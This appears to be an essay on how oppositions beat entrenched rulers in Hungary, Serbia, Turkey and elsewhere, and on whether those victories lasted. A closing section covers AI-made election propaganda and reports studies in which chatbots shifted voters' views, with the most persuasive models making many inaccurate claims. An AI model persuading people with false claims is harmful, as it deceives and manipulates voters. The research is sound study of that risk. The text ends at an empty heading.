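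Tisza won 3.39 million list votes, about 1.4 million more than the six-party alliance had in 2022. Many came from new voters. Turnout rose from 70.2 to 79.6 per cent, according to *Országgyűlési választások Magyarországon* (2026), from the Hungarian statistics office, KSH, and the number of valid list votes rose by roughly 700,000. OSW notes that turnout rose most in constituencies where Tisza already expected to do well. Even if Tisza had won all the additional votes, they would account for only about half of the 1.4 million. Fidesz lost about 600,000 votes. These are net changes, so they don't show how many individuals switched, but the result is very hard to explain unless a large number of former Fidesz voters backed Tisza.

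The electoral system turned Tisza's clear win into a two-thirds majority, enough to change the constitution. Tisza took 96 of the 106 constituencies but only 45 of the 93 list seats. If all 199 seats had been proportional to the votes for parties above the threshold, it would have had about 109, still a majority but well short of two thirds. The system favoured whichever party came first, which for 16 years had been Fidesz. Orbán's government had designed it and had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies in 2024.

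### Reaching Hungarians without public television

Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint project of six civil society groups, estimates that pro-government outlets made up over 80 per cent of Hungary's traditional media. ODIHR found that the government and Fidesz together got about 65 per cent of the news airtime on M1, the public news channel, and that most of it was neutral or positive. Tisza got 29 per cent, most of it negative. The private channels RTL and ATV were balanced, so the opposition still had some access to television. RTL, which is foreign-owned, also gave all parties free advertising time.

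Tisza did much of its campaigning in person. Magyar spent months touring the country, and from July 2024 his supporters formed local groups called Tisza Islands. As CDDRL points out, these groups gave the party a presence well outside Budapest, where earlier opposition activity had been concentrated. The party also raised money by selling supporters "change-the-system cards".

New EU rules that Tisza had no part in probably helped it online by removing one of Fidesz's advantages. Fidesz had dominated Facebook by buying advertisements, but in October 2025 the site's owner, Meta, stopped accepting political ads in the European Union because of the rules. Google had stopped too. Some Fidesz candidates got around the ban, and the party posted a great deal, including videos made with AI. By Political Capital's figures, Fidesz politicians posted twice as often as Tisza's, but Tisza's candidates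 reached two to three times as many people. That reach may not have changed many minds, since people may have watched Magyar's videos because they had already turned against Orbán.

### An easy count and a quick concession

Tisza had little trouble proving that it had won. Hungarian law doesn't provide for non-partisan domestic observers, but parties can appoint members to the commissions that run the polling stations. International observers found party-appointed members at almost all of the 1,431 stations they visited, and criticised only three of the 122 counts they watched. The election office published results for each polling station from eight in the evening, so any party could compare them with its own members' records.

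The worst abuses happened before the count. ODIHR received credible reports of vote-buying, and of pressure on people who depended on public work schemes or social services, many of them Roma. Two weeks before the election, a civic group released a documentary alleging that voters had been bought or intimidated in 53 constituencies. Postal voting was also vulnerable, because anyone could collect and deliver other people's ballots, and organisations close to Fidesz did. According to Diplomacy & Trade (2026), Fidesz won 84 per cent of the 335,595 valid postal votes, which gave it one extra seat. This might have mattered a great deal in a close election.

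Orbán conceded within hours. Şar and Musil attribute this mainly to Hungary's EU membership. Orbán had tilted elections by methods he could defend as lawful, and never tried to have Magyar arrested, because openly breaking democratic rules would have led to court cases and cost Hungary money. Erdoğan faces no such constraints, and his government later jailed İmamoğlu.

The argument is plausible, but the EU was already withholding billions of euros from Hungary, and this had not changed Orbán's behaviour much. The size of the defeat may have been a more immediate reason for him to concede. He was almost 15 points behind, the results from each polling station were public, and he would have had to ask police and judges to overrule 3.4 million voters for him. He also had grounds to think he could concede without ending his career, since he had lost office in 2002 and won it back eight years later.

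### Serbia's Student List

The protests in Serbia began after a concrete canopy at the railway station in Novi Sad, the country's second city, collapsed in November 2024 and killed sixteen people. Students blamed corruption and occupied their universities. In March 2025 more than 300,000 people joined them in Belgrade. Vučić resigned as president in late September 2026, eight months early, intending to become prime minister after a snap election.

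The Student List was only about a month old on election day, but the movement behind it was well prepared. Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, writes in *A New Day for Democracy* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) that it had no visible leaders but a deep organisation, which found respected candidates for all 250 places. Having no visible leader may have helped the students, because the pro-government press had no single person to discredit. Tisza, by contrast, communicated almost entirely through Magyar, so movements with different structures can evidently win.

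Vučić said on election night that no other list had won seats, except perhaps those of national minorities. The older opposition parties so lost their place in parliament. This is more surprising than what happened in Hungary, because Serbia elects its parliament by proportional representation in one nationwide constituency, and a list needs only 3 per cent of the vote to win seats. Nearly all the older parties' supporters seem to have preferred the students anyway.

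The students had little access to television audiences. The main channels with a national licence favoured Vučić, and the country had no functioning media regulator, according to the observer group CRTA. Two cable channels, N1 and Nova, covered the protests at length, but many people outside the cities did not watch them. To reach these people, students walked from city to city in 2025, sometimes for several days, and talked to residents of the towns and villages on the way. Many residents knew of the students only from television reports that they were violent or paid from abroad. It is hard to say how many votes the walks won. They began more than a year before the election, when no campaign was under way.

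### Photographed ballots

CeSID, which had counted votes in 2000, and CRTA both observed the election. CRTA reported violence, threats and pressure on voters during the campaign, in findings linked from its *Live from election day* (2026). *Live from election day* also summarises an interim report by OSCE observers, who raised concerns about the voter register, earlier recommendations that the authorities had not carried out, and pressure on observers.

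According to *Izbori u Srbiji* (2026), a report by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, CRTA had recorded people photographing their ballots at one in four polling stations by noon on election day. The share was one in two in Belgrade and one in three in the northern province of Vojvodina. At 9 per cent of stations, CRTA found combinations of irregularities that could point to attempts to control how people voted. At two stations, someone had put several ballots into the box at once. By eleven o'clock, CeSID had counted more than 120 irregularities at a sample of 750 stations, and some of its observers could not get in.

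A photograph of a marked ballot undoes the secrecy of the vote. Vote buyers, and employers who threaten to fire people, normally can't tell whether a voter has obeyed, but the photograph gives them proof. CRTA also reported to the police in Novi Sad a suspected case of an older method, in which a voter arrived with a ballot already filled in, put it in the box and carried a blank one out. An organiser can then fill in the blank ballot and give it to the next voter, who brings back another.

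The one-in-four figure counts stations where observers saw at least one photograph, so it doesn't measure how many votes were bought. Some people may just have wanted a picture to show their friends. But the figure does suggest that the practice was widespread, and an independent count can't detect this kind of cheating.

Hungarian volunteers also came to observe. Euronews' *En Serbie, la présence d'observateurs électoraux hongrois dissuade les fraudeurs* (2026) reports that they deterred fraud, and that many people in Serbia and Hungary saw vote-buying in the poorest villages as the main obstacle to a change of government. The deterrent effect is believable, but vote-buyers could have moved to villages without observers.

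The students' lead was probably too large for such methods to overcome. Serbia had 6.45 million registered voters and 8,392 polling stations. More than half of them had voted by three in the afternoon, so a lead of 12 points meant at least 400,000 votes, or an average of nearly 50 per polling station. Vučić's side would have needed that many extra votes on top of any it had already bought.

### Why did Vučić concede?

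Vučić conceded the same night, before the official results were complete. "Based on a stratified sample, it's clear that we lost this election," he told supporters, according to Meduza's *Serbia's former President Aleksandar Vučić concedes defeat in parliamentary election* (2026). A stratified sample draws polling stations from each type of area, such as villages and big cities, so that each type has its proper weight. Oppositions have usually needed such estimates to prove that a ruler has lost, but here the ruler used one himself. He was behind by far more than any likely margin of error.

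His reasons for accepting the estimate are less certain. Two years of protests had shown that hundreds of thousands of people would come out if he tried to steal the election. He also had something to lose by refusing, because his party would be by far the largest in opposition, with about 105 seats, and his resignation meant that a presidential election was due soon. Unlike Orbán, he had no EU membership rights to lose, because Serbia was only a candidate. This makes EU membership look less essential to a peaceful concession than Şar and Musil suggest.

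### Did it matter that voters united, even though the parties had not?

Şar and Musil think the broad alliances were much of the problem. In their view, parties that have to bargain over every decision can't run a disciplined campaign or look ready to govern, and each partner gives the ruler something to attack. A single party avoids this and can still attract supporters of all the others. They also cite Turkey's local elections in March 2024, when the CHP ran almost alone and most other opposition parties fielded their own candidates. Opposition voters backed the CHP as the strongest of these parties, and it won the largest share of the national vote, ahead of Erdoğan's AKP.

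The Turkish comparison is the weakest of the three. Voters often use local elections to punish a government they would not vote out nationally. In 2024, many AKP supporters stayed at home, and others voted for a small Islamist party that had backed Erdoğan the year before. The CHP also owed part of its success to mayors who had first won in 2019 with the help of allies.

Hungary's older parties did coordinate, though only by leaving the contest. Atlantic Council's *Magyar's victory in Hungary should be studied by other opposition movements* refers to a "Tisza-led coalition" and concludes that parties should put aside their divisions. But the four parties that stood aside would probably not have saved Orbán by running. If they had taken 5 points from Tisza, Tisza would still have led by about 48 to 39. They withdrew because their voters had already left, much as parties elsewhere have united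 once a ruler was in trouble.

A single challenger isn't always necessary either. In Poland in 2023, three opposition lists together won about 54 per cent of the vote and removed a government that had weakened the courts and taken over public television. This was enough because Poland elects its parliament by proportional representation and all three lists cleared the threshold. In Hungary's constituencies, an opposition split three ways like this could have let Fidesz win a majority of seats with less than 40 per cent of the vote.

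### Were the old parties too unpopular to win?

The 2024 European election is good evidence that Hungary's older opposition parties were themselves an obstacle to beating Orbán. All the opposition parties faced the same government, media and scandal that summer, but Tisza won almost four times as many votes as the DK-led list. DK's leader, the former prime minister Ferenc Gyurcsány, had admitted in a speech leaked in 2006 that his party had lied to the country, which caused riots. Orbán had spent years campaigning against him. Similar attacks did not work on Magyar, who had been in Fidesz and took conservative positions on migration.

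But a new leader is not enough. Márki-Zay, a conservative mayor who belonged to none of the six parties, could also claim to be different from the old opposition. But people who voted for him in 2022 were voting for DK and the Socialists too. The students and Magyar offered candidates without that history, which seems to be the clearest difference between the winning and losing campaigns in both countries.

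In other countries, older parties and politicians have also succeeded. The CHP is Turkey's oldest party, and Malaysia's opposition won under Mahathir, a 92-year-old former prime minister. Mahathir and Magyar had both left the ruling party and could appeal to its voters as one of their own. The students hadn't come from the ruling party, but they hadn't belonged to any opposition party either.

### How much did prices and corruption do?

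The economy also worsened between Hungary's two elections. Before the 2022 vote Orbán gave families large tax refunds, paid pensioners an extra month's pension and capped the price of petrol. Inflation passed 25 per cent in early 2023, the highest in the EU, and the economy stagnated. Political Capital concludes that the crises had weakened Orbán's majority so much that he could no longer hide people's discontent. The six-party alliance might therefore have done much better in 2026 than in 2022, though its parties' 2024 results make a win doubtful.

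Turkey shows that a bad economy is not enough by itself to defeat a ruler. Official inflation had exceeded 80 per cent in late 2022 and was still around 40 per cent when people voted. Earthquakes in February 2023 had killed more than 50,000 people, many of them in badly built blocks of flats. Erdoğan raised wages, allowed millions of people to retire early, and still won. Serbia's economy, by contrast, had been growing fairly well when the protests began over sixteen deaths that many people attributed to corruption.

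*Post-illiberal Transitions* (Enyedi, 2026) examines governments hostile to liberal democracy that have lost power since 2015, including those in Malaysia, Brazil, Poland and Hungary. Splits in the ruling elite played a minor part overall. Economic discontent and mobilised citizens mattered more, although neither guaranteed a change of government. Enyedi found no general recipe, but oppositions tended to succeed when they connected democracy to everyday material concerns, blamed economic problems on corruption and arbitrary rule, and offered a transparent government bound by rules.

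Malaysia fits the point about elites badly because Mahathir led the opposition there. Hungary fits better because Magyar took no important Fidesz politicians with him. Tisza's campaign also closely matches Enyedi's description. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that the party blamed rising prices and failing public services on a corrupt system, and promised to recover the EU money that Orbán's conduct had blocked. This meant that voters who cared little about judicial independence could see how it affected services such as their local hospital.

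Enyedi's survey includes only governments that fell, so it can't show how often the same message failed. Turkey's opposition used a similar message in 2023 and lost. It blamed the currency's collapse on Erdoğan's one-man rule, promised to restore the powers of parliament and published a programme with more than 2,000 goals. Şar and Musil think few voters could tell from the programme how the opposition's six parties would govern together.

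## Did the victories last?

An opposition that beats a competitive authoritarian ruler may then tilt the next election in its own favour, so it also matters whether voters can remove the winners. In 1991 the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a stricter test for democracies, under which the winners of the first free election must lose a later one and leave peacefully, and the party that beats them must later do the same. By the weaker test, the five cases have done fairly well, except Istanbul, where the winner is in prison.

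| Place | Later elections at which the incumbent lost | What happened to the winning alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2006, 2010, 2012, 2020, 2023 | Served a full term despite splits |
| Serbia | 2003, 2012, 2026 | Broke up within a year |
| Ukraine (presidency) | 2010, 2019 | The president dismissed his main ally after seven months |
| Malaysia | 2022 | Lost power in 2020 when some of its members changed sides |
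| Istanbul | None | Voters re-elected the mayor in 2024; he has been in prison since March 2025 |

### Slovakia keeps changing its government

Slovakia's four-party government quarrelled over privatisation and the rights of the Hungarian minority, but all its members wanted to join the EU. Mečiar's party came first again in the 2002 election, but the other parties still refused to govern with it. Slovakia joined NATO and the EU in the spring of 2004.

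Robert Fico, the politician who has dominated Slovakia since then, came from the winning side. He was a deputy for the Party of the Democratic Left, which had refused to save Mečiar in 1998. He left in 1999 to found his own party, Smer, and became prime minister in 2006 with Mečiar's party as a junior partner. He lost office in 2010, won it back in 2012, and resigned in 2018 after the murder of the investigative journalist Ján Kuciak led to huge protests. Smer lost the 2020 election and won the next one, in 2023.

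Since his return, Fico's government has abolished the special prosecutor's office that handled high-level corruption. It has also replaced the public broadcaster with a new one and let ministers and the parliamentary majority choose its council. Orbán began similarly. But Slovak voters have voted out five governments since Mečiar's, including two led by Fico's party, so Slovakia passes the test more clearly than the others. The election due in 2027 will show how much Fico's changes matter.

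### Milošević's old allies return in Serbia

Serbia's winners were soon fighting one another. Koštunica, the Yugoslav president, and Đinđić, the Serbian prime minister, disagreed about the war crimes tribunal, Kosovo and the police. Pop-Eleches and Robertson (2014), in *After the Revolution*, describe how in 2002 Đinđić expelled 45 of Koštunica's deputies from parliament for boycotting its meetings. He ignored a constitutional court ruling that cast doubt on his power to do so, then used his larger majority to appoint six new constitutional judges, who promptly ruled in his favour. Milošević's party might have behaved in much the same way, though Đinđić later reinstated the deputies.

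The new government also left most of the security services alone. Koštunica thought it irresponsible to experiment with the police while they were obeying him. In March 2003 a criminal gang working with members of the Red Berets murdered Đinđić. A court later convicted the unit's former commander of organising the killing. He had reportedly promised Đinđić that he would stay out of the revolution. An opposition that needs security forces to change sides can hardly threaten to purge them, but leaving them in place afterwards can be dangerous, as it was in Serbia.

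Elections were nevertheless free for about a decade. In 2012 the governing Democrats lost to the Progressives, an offshoot of an extreme nationalist party, who formed a government with Milošević's Socialists. Aleksandar Vučić, a Progressive leader who had been Milošević's information minister, became prime minister in 2014 and president in 2017. Businesses friendly to him acquired much of the media, and by 2020 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political systems, no longer classed Serbia as a democracy. Voters did not remove his party until October 2026.

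Serbia's voters removed the governing party in 2012, and the country's democracy then declined under the party that won. A peaceful handover shows that the outgoing government accepted the rules, but we can't infer from it whether the new government will.

### Why coalitions against a ruler break up

Researchers call an alliance like Serbia's a negative coalition. Its members disagree on most important questions and are united mainly by their opposition to the ruler. *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (Beissinger 2013), a study of participants in Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution, argues that this kind of revolution tends to produce such coalitions. Its leaders need hundreds of thousands of people in the capital within days, so they can't choose supporters who agree with one another, and they do better to talk only about the ruler. Once he has gone, they have to make decisions on which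 their supporters may disagree, such as setting taxes and appointing ministers.

The evidence comes partly from a March 2005 survey of 1,801 Ukrainians. Beissinger reports in *Why we should be sober about the long term prospects*, an article about the research, that the protesters fell into three roughly equal groups: socialists, nationalists who favoured markets and nationalists who opposed them. Only 34 per cent of the protesters wanted a multiparty system, while 38 per cent did not. Language united them much more than policy did, since 92 per cent called Ukrainian their native language, compared with 31 per cent of the revolution's opponents.

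Some of these answers may look worse than they are. Ukraine had dozens of parties, many of them fronts for businessmen, so people could dislike the party system without wanting a dictator. The protesters also supported a multiparty system at least as much as other Ukrainians did. Nineteen per cent of respondents said they had taken part, which would be about seven million adults. Even with rallies in many cities, some of them probably claimed a part in the revolution only after it had succeeded.

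The coalition's party leaders also have new options once the ruler is out. Before the vote, they need one another to beat him. Afterwards, his old party may still hold many seats, and it can offer a small coalition party more than that party's allies do.

In Ukraine, the winning coalition split. Yushchenko made Tymoshenko prime minister, as he had promised, but dismissed her in September 2005 while their camps accused each other of corruption. In the parliamentary election the following March, Tymoshenko's bloc won 129 seats, Yushchenko's 81 and Oleksandr Moroz's Socialists 33. Together they had 243 seats, more than the 226 needed for a majority. But after months of bargaining over posts, Moroz allied with Yanukovych, whose party had 186 seats, and the Communists, who had 21, for a total of 240. Moroz became speaker and Yanukovych prime minister, a post made much more powerful by the constitutional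 changes Moroz had demanded in 2004.

An early election in 2007 gave the Orange parties another narrow majority, but their government collapsed after about a year. In *Pluralism by default*, Riabchuk saw the collapse as a sign that Ukraine still had political competition mainly because nobody was strong enough to end it.

In February 2010, after a severe recession, Yanukovych beat Tymoshenko for the presidency by 49 per cent to 45.5 in an election that international observers praised. He then concentrated power, as Vučić would later do in Serbia, but faster. Within eight months the constitutional court had restored the strong presidency of Kuchma's time, and in 2011 a court sent Tymoshenko to prison. Protests began in late 2013 and ended after about a hundred people had died in Kyiv and Yanukovych had fled to Russia. In 2019 Ukrainians voted out his successor, Petro Poroshenko, by 73 per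 cent to 24. Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in 2024 because its law forbids elections under martial law, which was in force after Russia invaded.

Malaysia's alliance broke up over the promise that had held it together, which was that Mahathir would hand over the premiership to Anwar. The king pardoned Anwar within a week of the 2018 election, but Mahathir never set a date for the handover. In February 2020 most of Mahathir's party, Bersatu, left the coalition, along with 11 of PKR's members of parliament. Mahathir resigned. The king interviewed the members of parliament and appointed Bersatu's president, Muhyiddin Yassin, who governed with UMNO and PAS. PKR had accepted the 2018 deal partly because parliament could remove a prime minister who broke his word. Ambitious members used the same power to bring down the government, and UMNO returned to office after 22 months,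 without having won an election.

In the November 2022 election, Pakatan Harapan won 82 of the 222 seats, while UMNO's coalition, which held the premiership, fell to 30. Anwar finally became prime minister, but only with UMNO's support. Malaysia therefore passes the test, since an election again changed who led the government, although the party voters had twice rejected kept a share of power. Earlier that year, parliament had amended the constitution so that members who leave their party lose their seats. The rule makes defections like those of individual PKR members harder, but a whole party can still change sides.

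Slovakia's coalition was also a negative one, but it lasted. Its members shared the task of qualifying for EU membership, which would take several years, and the EU could refuse to admit Slovakia if they failed. Serbia and Ukraine had no comparable offer within reach, and Malaysia had none at all. Slovakia is only one case, but Beissinger also thinks that revolutions by such coalitions tend to produce unstable democracies unless they have both exceptional leaders and strong incentives from abroad.

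### Istanbul's mayor in prison

Istanbul's voters re-elected İmamoğlu by about 11 percentage points in March 2024, which made him the obvious challenger to Erdoğan at the presidential election due in 2028. On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University annulled his degree, and presidential candidates must have one. Police detained him the next morning, four days before the CHP was due to nominate him.

The main case against him concerns corruption in the city government. The trial of about 400 defendants opened on 9 March 2026. Prosecutors want him sentenced to between 828 and 2,352 years for bribery, rigging public tenders and other offences, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial*. İmamoğlu denies the charges and calls the case political. The court has not reached a verdict. On 2 November, Hürriyet Daily News' *Court to hear witnesses as 3rd hearing opens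 in Istanbul Municipality* reported that the court was about to hear 60 witnesses and complainants, some of them secret. It must then examine the evidence and hear the prosecutor's final opinion. On 26 November the Constitutional Court found that his long detention had not violated his rights, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish top court rejects İmamoğlu's appeal against arrest*.

Two smaller cases could end his career sooner. In September a court sentenced him to two years and one month for insulting a former district mayor, and banned him from politics. Judges had acquitted him twice on the same charge, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu handed jail term, political ban in insult case*. On 18 November he received the same sentence and another ban in a case about the CHP's 2023 convention, according to Reuters' *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed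 Istanbul mayor* (2026). He can appeal, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Ekrem Imamoglu?* (2026). If a ban becomes final, the city council will choose a new mayor, and The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026) suggests that Erdoğan's supporters could take over the city. The CHP won control of the council in 2024, but the party has since split.

A court contributed heavily to that split. In May 2026 it annulled the 2023 vote that had made Özgür Özel the CHP's leader and reinstated Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who had lost to Erdoğan in 2023. ABC News' *Deposed Turkish opposition leader forms 'New Party' to challenge Erdogan* (2026) reports that Özel and 90 other deputies left in July to found the New Party, which İmamoğlu has joined. Police have also detained hundreds of mayors and officials from CHP-run municipalities over two years.

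The government insists that the courts are independent, and some of the charges may have substance. But within fourteen months İmamoğlu, Erdoğan's strongest rival, was stripped of his degree and jailed, and the main opposition party lost its elected leader. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Istanbul's voters had re-elected İmamoğlu, and the national authorities removed him before the next election.

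### How much democracy did electoral revolutions bring?

In *Electoral Protests and Democratization Beyond the Color Revolutions*, Kalandadze and Orenstein (2009) examined all electoral revolutions worldwide since 1991, including those that failed. They concluded that even the successful ones had brought little or no democratic progress. They argued that the movements concentrated too much on elections and left other obstacles to democracy in place, and that international influence had done more for democracy in postcommunist Europe. Wahman similarly found that the gains after united oppositions competed were short-lived.

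Of the five cases, their conclusion applies directly only to Serbia and Ukraine. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a revolution. Countries where crowds have to force a ruler out mostly have weak courts and police who serve the government, so they would probably have made slow progress anyway. Little improvement after a revolution doesn't mean that Serbia would have been as free if Milošević had stayed in power.

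Pop-Eleches and Robertson found more varied results when they used separate ratings for elections, media, courts and corruption between 2000 and 2012. Serbia improved on all four and nearly caught up with its Balkan neighbours. Ukraine's media became much freer while its courts got worse. Georgia greatly reduced corruption but not government pressure on the media, and Kyrgyzstan declined until a second uprising in 2010. On the whole, the four countries moved closer to what one would expect from their wealth, history and neighbours, but a revolution that removed an unusually bad ruler did not lift a country far above similar ones.

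Ukraine did better on elections and media than they expected. They think one reason was that its east and west were about equally large, so neither side's politicians could dominate for long. Yushchenko's government was a disappointment, but some of the freedoms Ukrainians had won in 2004 outlasted it. The freer media survived Yanukovych's first years and reported on the corruption that helped bring him down.

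### Rulers learned from these defeats

Other governments studied the electoral revolutions carefully. Finkel and Brudny (2012), in *No more colour! Authoritarian regimes and colour revolutions in Eurasia*, compare how Russia, Belarus, Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Iran responded. They group the measures into five types:

- isolation, such as refusing to register foreign organisations or denying visas to election observers
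- marginalisation, which includes changing election laws and keeping opponents off television
- distribution of money and jobs to people whose support the ruler needs
- repression of activists, parties or protesters
- persuasion, especially the claim that foreign governments are behind the opposition.

Many of these measures targeted things the Serbian and Ukrainian oppositions had relied on. Independent election monitoring almost disappeared in Russia, leaving fewer people to expose a false count. Russia also banned joint party lists in 2005. Finkel and Brudny's *Russia and the colour revolutions* (2012) describes how the authorities built up a youth movement, Nashi ("Ours"), to counter groups like Otpor and Pora. Its members could get internships at the state gas company. Azerbaijan's ruling family mainly tried to prevent splits among rich and powerful insiders, whom it saw as more dangerous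 than the poor. Ó Beacháin and Polese's *What Happened to the Colour Revolutions?* likewise found that governments had learned the protesters' techniques and used them against the opposition.

All six governments survived the period, so the comparison can't establish that these measures saved them. Finkel and Brudny's contributors also offer other reasons for their survival. Lukashenko had real popular support in 2006, and many Tajiks feared that protests would lead to another civil war. Iran's propaganda did not prevent mass protests over the 2009 election, and the authorities had to crush them by force. In Armenia, whose rulers had defeated several protest movements, demonstrators forced the prime minister out in 2018.

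Barring a challenger before the vote may be more effective than any of this, because an opposition cannot use tally sheets to prove a win by a candidate who was never on the ballot. But a ruler has to bar everyone who might win. Tsikhanouskaya in Belarus and González in Venezuela both replaced better-known politicians whom the authorities had kept out, and both seem to have won the most votes. The Turkish authorities have gone further, since the courts have also changed the leadership of the party that would have chosen a substitute.

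An opposition therefore can't assume that a method will work just because it worked in Belgrade or Kyiv. Parallel counts, youth movements and joint candidates worked in 2000 and 2004 partly because the rulers had not prepared for them. Finkel and Brudny advise activists to keep changing their strategies. Even a ruler who has prepared can lose. Vučić had served in the government that fell in 2000 and knew those methods better than almost any other ruler, but he lost in 2026 to a student movement with no visible leader for a court to ban.

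## What has AI changed so far for rulers and oppositions?

So far, AI has changed campaigning much more than vote counting or the handover of power. In Hungary and Serbia in 2026, government supporters used it to make many videos attacking the opposition, and both governments lost. Opposition movements have also used AI, often to get around bans and the threat of arrest. The best evidence that AI helps a ruler stay in power concerns the policing of protest in China, which has no competitive national elections.

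### Fidesz's war videos

Three months before Hungary's election, Szelényi warned in *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election* (2026) that Fidesz would use unprecedented methods of manipulation to keep power. Fidesz turned to AI partly because it could no longer freely buy advertisements. Before Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, Fidesz and its allies had spent €9.2 million on them in nine months, 87 per cent of all such spending on the two platforms in Hungary, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026). Some advertisers kept trying to get political ads past the filters, and AI-made videos seemed to get through more easily than other material. In one cartoon, a fox warned animals living beside the river Tisza about a new property tax.

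*Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the videos that people watched or argued about most. Nearly all came from Fidesz, the government or the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a group that campaigned for Fidesz. In February 2026 Fidesz posted a realistic 33-second film in which a girl waits for her father to come home from war while his captors execute him. Fidesz argued in the accompanying text that Péter Magyar would send Hungarians to fight in Ukraine. NEM showed Magyar dragging a young man from his home to serve in the army, and muttering in a straitjacket. Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's campaign chief (no relation), posted a video in which Magyar seemed to talk about pension cuts, using words that other people linked to Magyar's party had said.

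Magyar's party relied on more familiar kinds of distortion. Its programme wrongly implied that some prices had risen 15- to 24-fold since 2010, according to *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. The Democratic Coalition, which wanted to take the vote away from Hungarians living abroad, was the only significant user of AI videos on the opposition side. A news site linked to the Coalition posted six realistic clips in which Hungarians abroad say they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz, each ending in mocking laughter.

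The view counts exaggerate how many people the videos reached. A NEM video about a "Tisza Santa Claus" who brings families harmful presents had 17 million plays in a country with 8.1 million voters. The advertisements for it reached about 1.9 million different users, so many people must have played it several times or scrolled past as it started. Videos aimed at small audiences could matter more. Two obscure Facebook pages ran 473 advertisements with AI-made war scenes in a single constituency, where the justice minister was standing. Four of the videos got around 200,000 plays each in a constituency of about 76,000 voters.

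### Borrowed faces in Serbia

In Serbia, BBC journalists found an anonymous network of 56 Facebook pages that had paid to promote attacks on the Student List and other opposition candidates. Vajdaság MA's *Nagymama udvarától a politikai lejáratásig* (2026) puts the total spending at more than €160,000. Most of the pages were created on 9 and 10 September, just as the campaign began, and had names like "The scent of grandma's yard". Some had only a few dozen followers, but a few of their videos got millions of views.

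A typical video showed a presenter with a lifelike face reading out accusations in unnatural Serbian. Oslobođenje's *BBC otkrio mrežu od 56 Facebook stranica koje su plaćale oglase* (2026) reports that one woman had a different voice in each of three videos. The BBC identified three of the dozen or more presenters, including children's entertainers from near Bucharest. One woman said nobody had asked her permission to use her likeness and that she had nothing to do with Serbian politics. Another presenter appeared on 29 pages, accusing the rector of Belgrade University of passing off a private trip as a conference.

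Nobody has established who ordered the videos. The payments were all in Romanian lei, and a Romanian marketing company, Bmobile, paid for at least three of the advertisements. Its past clients include Victor Ponta, a former Romanian prime minister who became an honorary adviser to Vučić in 2016. That connection is suggestive but doesn't prove that Vučić's party was involved. Neither the party nor Bmobile answered the BBC's questions. Meta removed at least 441 advertisements that attacked the students or promoted the ruling party, and the pages disappeared after the election.

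AI may have played a smaller part in Serbia than in Hungary. Stefan Janjić, of the fact-checking site FakeNews Tragač, said in Mašina's *Kampanja protiv Srdanovića* (2026) that he had never seen so much disinformation in a campaign. But he had expected more of it to be AI-made. He thought many of the new pages targeted undecided voters, who might stay home if they came to believe all politicians were equally bad.

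### Did the videos win any votes?

Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* concludes that the Hungarian videos mostly reinforced what people already believed. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent in 2026, despite the videos about war. In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March 2026, 90 per cent called the use of AI-made or manipulated videos in politics completely unacceptable.

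This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it. Fear of war might also have fallen further without the videos. In the same survey, 73 per cent said they had seen political videos they thought were AI-made, and 37 per cent of those had believed one and later learned it was fake. The survey could not count people who were fooled and never found out. Only 53 per cent of Fidesz supporters remembered seeing such videos, compared with 88 per cent of Tisza's. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of them or recognised fewer as fake.

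Political Capital argued in its April paper that the campaign must have had a considerable effect, since Fidesz still won 36 per cent of the vote inside Hungary. But Fidesz had won a larger share in every election since 2010, mostly before anyone could make such videos. Neither argument separates the effect of AI from those of public television, party loyalty and the rest of the campaign.

### Chatbots that argue

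Researchers can measure persuasion properly by randomly assigning what people see. Two large studies published in December 2025 did this, but they tested chatbot conversations rather than videos.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, recruited about 6,000 people in the United States, Canada and Poland before national elections. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random, and rated the candidates before and afterwards. Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements tested during the previous two American elections. Harris supporters moved about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots shifted opposing voters by about 10 points.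 The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of them false, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts and evidence.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 707 political issues. A conversation changed people's opinions at least 40 per cent more than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point on average.

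Training a model to persuade helped much more. A small, freely available model trained this way roughly matched GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, so a ruling party would not necessarily need help from a leading AI company. The most persuasive version moved people's views by about 16 points, but almost 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful.

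These effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign, because the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most voters would have no reason to do. If 5 per cent of voters talked to a ruling party's chatbot, and 4 in every 100 of them switched from the challenger to the incumbent, 0.2 per cent of all voters would have switched and the gap between the candidates would change by 0.4 points. If half of all voters talked to it, the gap would change by 4 points.

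Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take this problem into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $74, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning, but that traditional methods are still much easier to scale. All three studies took place in countries where voters could easily check a claim elsewhere. Someone who gets most of their news from state television might be more easily persuaded by false claims, or by true ones they had never heard.

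### A speech from prison

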